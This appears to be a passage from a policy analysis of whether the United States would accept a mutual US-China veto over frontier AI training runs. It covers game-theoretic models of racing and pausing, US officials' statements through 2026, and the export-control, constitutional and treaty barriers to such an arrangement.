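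The disagreement is over whether a state can affect what its rival does. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. A working veto would make that assumption false. Each state could stop the other's deployment and get 0, which is much better than −120 or −200. The larger the disaster, the more such a veto would be worth to both. Tan's model therefore gives a leader a reason to race when it cannot stop its rival, but a reason to accept a veto that is available and likely to work.

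### A pause and a veto

None of these models describes a mutual veto directly. Most describe a decision to slow down, which a state can later reverse. A leader that wanted time for safety research might welcome a pause but refuse to let its rival decide when the pause ended.

Suppose, using Aarne and Petrie's values, that the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a prize worth 1.5 and a present risk of 15 per cent. Racing now is worth 1.02. Suppose also that a few years of research during a pause have an even chance of cutting the risk to 5 per cent, which would raise the value of racing to 1.14. If the research fails, racing is still worth 1.02. A leader that can leave the pause when it likes therefore expects 1.08 on average and prefers the pause to racing now.

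Under a mutual veto, the leader could resume only if the follower agreed. Even at a 5 per cent risk, a resumed race is worth only 0.285 to the follower, compared with 1 from continued cooperation, so the follower would keep blocking. The leader couldn't profitably buy its consent either, because a resumed race is worth 1.425 to the two sides together, while continued cooperation is worth 2. The leader therefore refuses to sign, because it can expect only 1 from signing and 1.02 from refusing.

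In this example, a leader that put the present risk between 5 and about 17 per cent would accept a pause it could leave but reject a veto. Above about 17 per cent, it would accept either. The calculation assumes that waiting does no harm in itself and that the leader's odds are the same after the pause. If the follower caught up during the pause, the pause would be worth less to the leader, and the range would shrink.

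Aarne and Petrie see some merit in letting any major state block AI development, since the consequences could affect all of humanity. But they expect major states would not accept being kept from frontier research indefinitely. That objection is strongest for a state that expects its research to become safer. A leader that thought the danger would remain high would lose little by giving its rival a veto, because it would not want to resume research anyway.

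### Assumed numbers

The models show what a state should do if certain numbers are right, but nobody has measured those numbers. Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because the survey answers included the possibility that countries would coordinate, and because a race might also cause smaller catastrophes. Roussel and colleagues justify their 15 per cent with surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of comparable disasters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing laboratories at 75 and 25 per cent, and describes the model's numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

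These figures don't all measure the same thing, but the leader's decision depends heavily on which one is used. With winning worth 1.5, an 80 per cent leader would refuse Aarne and Petrie's agreement at a risk of 10 or 15 per cent and sign it at 25 or 75 per cent. The value of winning is even harder to estimate, because a survey of researchers can't show how much a government wants to dominate its rival.

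The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and the leader will decide by its own estimate. Roussel and colleagues think concern about losing control has been rising since 2023, but they assume a catastrophe would harm both states equally and leave differing beliefs to future work. If American officials put the risk at 5 per cent and Chinese officials at 30 per cent, the 80 per cent leader would refuse even if the Chinese officials were right.

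A government also contains people with competing interests. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, which can make a decision attractive in the short term even when it harms the country later. A president might reject a veto, even when accepting it is the rational choice in the model, because opponents would call it a surrender to China before the next election.

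## What has the United States government said and done?

No American official appears to have discussed a mutual veto in public, and nobody has formally asked Washington to accept one. The government's likely answer has to be inferred from what it has said about international regulation, pausing, and talks with China on dangerous models.

### The position in 2025

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, its main statement of AI policy. The plan describes a race for global dominance, and President Trump's opening message calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American technological dominance. The United States would not have that kind of dominance if a rival could stop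 its largest training runs.

Dodge and Hochberg complain that the plan mentions China twice and ignores Beijing's political goals. The plan does have a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, but that section is about who writes standards and codes of conduct for AI, a much smaller matter than who may train it.

The bluntest refusal came at the UN Security Council that September, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. A mutual veto is slightly different, because it would be a bargain between two governments with no international body above them. But an official who rejects UN control of American AI would presumably be even less willing to accept control by the Chinese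 government.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. AI had become a more urgent subject before the first meeting because Anthropic's Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China specialist Lizzi C. Lee explains that Beijing at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Chinese officials then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

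The US and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks on AI, but their governments described the agreement differently. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes both versions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue". Even Bessent's more ambitious version would restrain neither government, since it was meant to keep third parties from getting models that both countries would go on building.

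Bessent also said that Washington could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). This is the closest an official has come to describing the asymmetry between leader and follower. If Washington is comfortable talking because it leads, it probably won't welcome talks about suspending that lead.

### Washington, September 2026

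At a public event on 8 September, a few weeks after the AI company employees' petition, Bessent said: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is the closest thing to an official refusal of a bilateral halt.

Taken literally, Bessent's remark was an objection to stopping alone. A mutual veto would meet that objection, because it would let the United States stop Chinese training too. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation or that it might make no difference. Trump's comments fit the second reading. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he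 was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A Chinese promise to pause would not address that concern, because the United States would still be giving up the chance to pull further ahead.

Officials held the first session of the AI dialogue shortly before the Washington summit, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The setting was awkward because MacCarthy and Schonander had wanted the new talks to stay technical and leave out export controls altogether. They cited as a warning a 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and where the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

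The summit produced two agreements on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the official texts side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session due no later than November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text calls these the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, so the American title doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in Plan A's sense.

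The incident channel is also much weaker than a veto. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Nothing announced so far obliges either country to give notice of a planned training run, let alone wait for the other's permission. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

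### Shenzhen, November 2026

According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He also warned that the two sides "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. China's public summary listed none of those specific topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

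On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders favoured at least some minimal guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulation designed to control or suppress the technology. A power to shut down another country's frontier training is about as strong as regulation gets, so it seems very unlikely to count as a minimal guardrail.

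In an interview after the trip, Bessent described the other reported result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a narrower standard that would allow considerably more use of AI without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

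Even the stricter version would govern how armies use AI while leaving both countries free to train whatever they liked. It resembles Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already thought the policy was sensible, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it.

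Bessent added in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is close to the reasoning in Tan's model, where a state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. Bessent's September remark therefore seems to give only part of his view, because if the lead is a defence against Chinese AI, the United States has a reason to keep going even if China offers to stop.

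It is unclear whether the governments held the dialogue promised for November as a separate meeting. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had announced no date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation there may have been the promised session. Neither government appears to have published any results beyond what the leaders and Bessent said. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

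### What Washington has actually refused

The United States has explicitly rejected global regulation of AI. Kratsios did so at the UN, and Trump took much the same position in Shenzhen fourteen months later.

The administration has also said that it doesn't want to limit American industry, but its actions have been less consistent. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system, compulsory in practice, that developed in the summer of 2026. The government used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Chinese models with downloadable weights are exempt, so American companies currently face tighter restrictions in the United States than their Chinese competitors.

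These restrictions apply to releasing models rather than training them, but they show that the administration will hold back an American company when it sees a danger. It would probably object to a veto more because of who could impose the restraint than because of the restraint itself. Washington now decides when to restrict a model and when to lift the restriction, and it lifted the controls on Fable within weeks. Under a mutual veto, it would need Beijing's agreement to do so.

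The claim that the United States refuses to give China in particular a say is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The administration restricts the chips that China can buy, wants less Chinese influence even over technical standards, and describes the American lead as a defence against Chinese AI. A government with those policies would almost certainly reject a Chinese power to halt American training if someone proposed it tomorrow. The record is much less informative about a deal with better terms, or one proposed after a serious accident, because officials have never had to respond to either.

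### The case for refusing

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, make the fullest argument against binding terms. They think China favours arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat" while American law holds American companies to the rules, and because it knows it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. Slowing everyone else down while China tries to speed up, they argue, "generates net advantage for China".

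The argument that China is behind could hold even if China complied, since a country that is behind can catch up under a veto on frontier training runs without breaking any rule. Better inspections would address only the concern about cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg cite history to support the charge of cheating. Germany violated the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and the Soviet Union and later Russia had what they call an extremely poor record of compliance with arms control treaties, while American institutions kept the United States from cheating. They add that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, so a country that broke the rules could end up knowing more than one that obeyed. Similarly, if the United States and China promised not to train AI beyond a certain level and only China secretly broke the promise, only China would learn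 how such models behave and how to defend against them.

Dodge and Hochberg say the other parties to the treaty knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to respond. A mutual veto would also depend on political will, even if chips can enforce rules that a written agreement can't, because a government that used the veto to punish cheating would have to accept retaliation.

They conclude that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way" to keep the American advantage, and that the United States should restrict its adversaries' access to AI without seeking their cooperation. Their paper is not a statement of government policy, and it takes a harder line than the administration does. They criticise the 2026 National Defense Strategy for claiming, "quite without substance", that a decent peace acceptable to both countries is possible.

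The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is slightly more open to guardrails. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) advises officials to remain sceptical that guardrails will constrain China if nobody can enforce or verify them, which doesn't rule out those that can be enforced and verified. But Harding also warns against exchanging lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains, and a veto could be such an exchange even with perfect verification.

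Harding cites two recent cases as evidence that China is unreliable. China had promised in May to buy American farm goods, but its soybean purchases had only picked up in the weeks before the September summit. A deal for China to buy Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart because China feared depending on support that Washington could later restrict. The farm purchases do suggest slow compliance, but they are poor evidence that China would secretly train a forbidden AI. If China hesitates to buy aircraft because the United States might withhold support for them, it has even more reason to hesitate over chips that would stop working without regular American permission.

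### The case for talking

The Center for American Progress argues that the two countries can discuss slowing down without trusting each other, provided both understand how bad a loss of control would be. It thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to listen, because an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's hold on power. Chinese leaders probably believe they can manage their own laboratories, so they would worry most about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors. This is a guess about their beliefs, but it would explain why Beijing might want some influence over American training.

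Before the September talks, the Center proposed five things for the governments to work towards:

- an emergency channel for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development
- a regular working group on pacing, meaning deliberate control of the speed of AI development
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on how to align and control AI
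- a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from technological competition. CCTV also demanded that the United States first prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The Center thinks Washington has mostly met this demand, given how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI.

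The September summit produced the emergency channel and a dialogue that could become something like the working group. So far, the two sides have agreed on the parts of the list that require the leader to give up the least. Neither government has announced an agreement on pacing or a shared definition of a threat.

The Center argues that Americans might benefit from publishing methods for controlling AI even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use them to make their own models safer. For safety research, this is a good answer to the complaint that only the United States would comply. It doesn't apply to training, because China would gain on the United States if only the United States held back its best models.

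MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, also favour talks but want much less from them. They recommend regular exchanges between technical experts on problems such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreliable software. Each side would describe how it tests for these dangers and what it does about them, but neither would adopt a safety measure only because the other had agreed to. They reject a binding treaty and don't want the talks to aim even for shared norms, though they accept that the two sides might discuss red lines and limits on releasing models once they had built some trust.

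This approach largely avoids the problem of cheating, because a country that takes a precaution for its own reasons loses nothing if its rival breaks a promise. But it can't restrain a government that wants to keep going. A mutual veto is the kind of conditional bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks.

MacCarthy and Schonander also discuss a proposal from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official. McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". This goes further than the administration has gone, and further than MacCarthy and Schonander think wise. Yet McGuire also wants tighter export controls so that the United States keeps the largest lead it can. A person can therefore support talks with China, and even some limits on American AI, while firmly intending that the United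 States stay ahead.

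## Which US laws stand in the way of a Chinese veto?

Suppose a future president agreed to give Beijing a veto over frontier training runs. An American company plans a run at a data centre in Texas, and a Chinese official receives a file describing it and refuses permission. Under the agreement, the company must cancel the run. Under current US law, the official could probably read more of the file than one might expect, but the company would have no duty to cancel, and the president probably couldn't create that duty without Congress.

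### What the official could read

The Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Showing a Chinese official around a US laboratory could therefore require the same licence as sending documents to Beijing.

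Whether US export regulations require a licence to share information about a training run with a Chinese official depends on what the official would learn. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Most technology is not on a control list and can go to China without a licence, unless the Commerce Department has restricted the recipient or the purpose. A summary of the run's size, dates and aims would probably need no licence, while detailed designs for the chips would. The company's unpublished training code is a less certain case, because the regulations apply to it but no entry on the list seems to cover it specifically.

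The rules on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, changed recently. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although some legal commentary, including the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats the May announcement as its end. Commerce formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues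 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

So no entry now covers weights as such. This has a limited effect on a veto, because a run that hasn't started has no weights to share. The official would want them only later, for example to test a half-trained model before letting the company continue.

A brief look at something doesn't always count as an export either. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology. An official who read the source code would receive an export, but one who watched a counter showing how much computation the run had used would learn very little about the technology.

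Commerce could tighten these rules by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement. It also requires a licence for anything under its jurisdiction that goes to Chinese military intelligence, so the need for a licence could depend on which official Beijing chose.

Beijing would presumably want technical experts to read the file too, and some of them work for organisations on the Entity List. Sending American goods or technology to a listed organisation requires a licence. Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, to the list in March 2025. A separate rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule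 on hold until 10 January 2027.

Classified information is a bigger problem, because it includes some of the best evidence about how dangerous a model is. Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that publishing the test's thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment. The Chinese official might therefore see the company's safety tests but not the government's.

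The president can declassify most such material or approve its release to a foreign government. Some of the nuclear results might be Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act protects, so the president couldn't simply hand those over.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose the company's commercial secrets without legal authority. The company could choose to send Beijing the file, but if it refused, the government would need a law that allowed the disclosure.

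### How American law admits foreign inspectors

Congress has already passed a law that lets international inspectors enter private American chemical plants. The 1998 law implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997. Inspection teams can include Chinese nationals unless the US government has objected to them in advance. The Commerce Department bureau that controls chip exports also escorts these inspectors, and its regulations contain a licence exception for official inspections under the convention.

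The act addresses several problems that a veto would raise. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. If another country has demanded the inspection because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The act protects confidential business information and lets companies seek damages from the United States for harm that inspectors cause. The president can also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

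New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspectors visited military bases, which aren't private property, so the government didn't need search warrants.

An AI agreement could copy many of these arrangements, but inspectors under both treaties could only look, count and report. They could not order the United States to remove a missile or close a chemical plant. Similar laws could give a Chinese official the file on a training run, but they would not oblige the company to follow the official's decision. The president's right to turn inspectors away would be even harder to reconcile with a veto, because Washington could use it whenever it expected a decision it disliked.

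### Licences for the hardware

A veto built into chips would require export licences at several points. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this requirement, which dates from 2023, is still in force. Under Plan A, China would build data centres in Canada, and any advanced American chips in them would need licences.

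The Commerce Department has been willing to grant some export licenses. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the country, and a company may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers.

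In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on American chips that it could not legally buy. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

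Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that Commerce uses to compare chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies above roughly 760 H100s. At the $40,000 price that Astral Codex Ten gives, those chips would cost about $30 million, which is very little for frontier training. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for some American-owned operations.

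The Commerce Department's stated purpose for the restrictions is to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's term for AI), as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Treasury Department, which also leads the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

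Engineers who tried to build a veto device together would run into other rules. American engineers would need a licence to share advanced chip designs with Chinese colleagues, and Commerce normally reviews such requests with a presumption of denial. Americans also need permission to help make the most advanced chips in China. An American kill switch in Chinese chips would probably involve Huawei and SMIC, both on the Entity List. The device might also fall under encryption controls, depending on its design.

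Even the messages that keep the chips running could count as exports. Since December 2024, the Commerce Department has required the same authorisation for a software key that unlocks controlled hardware as for the hardware itself. If a "continue" message is such a key, an American official might need a licence to send it to a controlled chip in China. A message from China to a chip in the United States would raise no export problem, because it would be entering the country.

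Chinese parts inside American data centres would raise a different problem, because the Commerce Department can block technology from foreign adversaries if it endangers American communications networks. It used this power in January 2025 to restrict Chinese software and hardware in connected cars. A Chinese component designed to switch off American data centres would be an obvious candidate for another ban.

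The Commerce Department could remove most of these obstacles by issuing licences or writing an exception like the one for chemical weapons inspectors. Congress may limit that freedom. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China.

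### Stopping an American training run

No federal statute clearly lets the government stop a private company from training a model in the United States. Without that power, it could not enforce a Chinese veto even if it wanted to.

The June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework, not a licensing system. Developers can ask the government whether a model meets its threshold for a "covered frontier model", and they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The order therefore cannot be the basis for a licensing system, though this wording doesn't prohibit one created under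 another law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that Trump's order doesn't define a covered frontier model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, however, the Commerce Department showed that it could act against a company that resisted.

On 12 June, Commerce told Anthropic in an "is informed" letter to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that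 Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but had never issued one this broad.

Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

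A similar letter could seriously disrupt a training run. If Commerce required a licence to share the new model's weights with foreign nationals, the laboratory would have to exclude researchers who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep out the people needed to fix a model's problems. But American staff could still finish the run, because training a model in Texas is not an export.

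The legal basis for the June letter was uncertain. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Anthropic does not release its technology to someone who queries Fable, because that person never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities anyway. But under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code (the version that runs on a computer) is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

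Other legal powers are no better suited to blocking a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the government would have to find such an interest in an American company's domestic run. The act also bars controls on "informational materials". The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs, but it didn't require them to get permission, and Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

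A president who simply ordered the company to stop would face a 1952 Supreme Court precedent. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled that no law allowed it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that agencies need a new law from Congress before they can require companies to get approval for AI models. They rely mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. They acknowledge that existing emergency powers might be enough in an emergency, but a standing veto would also have to work outside emergencies.

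Congress could set up an approval system. Mark and Scher compare one to the rules for nuclear reactors, whose builders need permission to construct the plant and then to operate it. An AI law could require one approval for training and another for release. They worry that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for AI, and requiring Chinese consent would presumably make it slower.

Most proposals in Congress deal with models that already exist. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would require companies to evaluate certain models before deployment and a draft bill on transparency and security testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems that have not gone through an Energy Department testing programme.

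Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved closer to supporting the legal power that a veto would require. In June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would also let it block risky training. Amodei would give this power to the US government, which could also use it to stop a training run at China's request if the law allowed that reason.

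A US office would have to exercise the veto power, and none currently has the job of deciding what to do if China objects to a training run. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot license them, while the security agencies have more authority but less of the relevant expertise.

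Under present law, the US government can obstruct Chinese training by controlling access to chips, as it did in November, but it has no clear power to stop the same training at an American company.

### Obeying a foreign government

Even if Congress gave an American agency the power to stop training, Congress would still have to decide whether China could direct the use of that power. The president could promise China a veto in a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or in an executive agreement, which doesn't. But an executive agreement can't give the president powers over American companies that neither the Constitution nor Congress has provided.

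The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also bars the United States from agreeing to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty or further legislation. An administration could argue that a commercial training run is not an armament. That argument would be weaker if the model could find flaws in an enemy's computer systems, or if officials had justified the veto by citing military dangers.

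A treaty alone might not bind the company either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ruling of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts, even though the United States had promised by treaty to obey it, because Congress had not passed a law to give it effect. The Court also held that the president could not order Texas to comply. A Chinese official's refusal would probably need a similar law to be enforceable.

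A federal appeals court came closer to the problem of a veto in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). Countries that had joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer later met and agreed on limits for a pesticide. An environmental group asked the court to enforce the limits. The judges refused. One reason was that treating these later decisions as law would let an international body make American law without Congress or the Senate, which would raise serious constitutional problems. Under a Chinese veto, a single foreign government would make the later decisions, ruling on each training run separately.

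Trade law offers a more encouraging precedent. Under NAFTA, panels that included Canadian or Mexican members could review American import duties, and American agencies had to follow their rulings. Critics argued that the Constitution allowed only properly appointed American officials to hold such power. An appeals court dismissed one challenge in 1997 without deciding that question, because the group that brought it had no standing to sue. American agreements on civil nuclear trade also commonly require both governments' consent before either reprocesses material that the other supplied. But these arrangements covered import duties and traded material, while a veto over training would cover an American company's own work at home.

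Congress could improve the veto's chances by forbidding frontier training until an American official certified that both governments had consented. The company could then challenge the official's decision in an American court. Congress can make a rule depend on other people's approval. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a tobacco inspection law that applied to a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it.

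China has no veto if this official can approve a run over its objection. But if the official has to follow every objection, the certificate is a formality, and a court might treat the decision as China's. Congress could compromise by listing the grounds on which China may object, such as evidence that a model could escape its developers' control. An American court could then check whether an objection fell within those grounds. Such a law would probably be easier to defend, but it would give China a narrower power than Plan A does.

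The company might also raise free speech and due process objections. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights, and that an approval system could survive a challenge if it had proper procedural safeguards. If Beijing refused without giving reasons, the company would have little to answer and an American judge would have little to review. Rules that stopped researchers from publishing would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

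### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays compensation, so the amendment would make a veto more expensive but would not prevent one.

The government probably wouldn't have to compensate a company for a short halt to training. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and Plan A's first stop lasts about six months. A company could also use its chips for other work if the veto covered only frontier training.

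A veto on all compute would give the company a stronger claim. At $40,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion, and they would earn nothing while switched off. Courts weigh the economic loss against the restriction's purpose and other factors, so the company could still lose if the government had acted to prevent a disaster.

Companies might also claim that the control devices take their property. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by letting a cable company install small boxes and wires on an apartment building. Companies could make the same argument about a device that someone else owns and permanently attaches to every chip. The government could respond by requiring companies to buy and own the devices, much as building codes require owners to install smoke detectors.

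Trade secrets can also count as property, as the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data. If the US government forced a company to reveal a valuable training method to a competitor's government, it might have to compensate the company for the lost advantage. Congress could specify in advance who would pay and where companies could sue, as it did in the chemical weapons law.

### Who could remove each barrier

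The table ranks the barriers from the easiest to remove to the hardest.

| Who could act | What stands in the way | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Licences for chips, designs and software keys; the Entity List | Grant licences or create an exception |
| President | Secrecy of most government tests; lack of an agreement with China | Declassify results; negotiate and sign |
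| Congress | No clear power to stop training; protection of trade secrets and nuclear data; money for compensation | Pass a law, with a two-thirds Senate vote as well if the agreement is a treaty |
| Courts, or a constitutional amendment | Doubts about giving a foreign government binding power; speech and due process claims | Uphold the law, or change the Constitution |

The export rules are the longest, but they would be the easiest for a determined president to change. Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in 18 days, and it issued the November chip rule without first asking for public comment. The government's lack of legal authority to stop training is a much greater barrier because no official can waive it.

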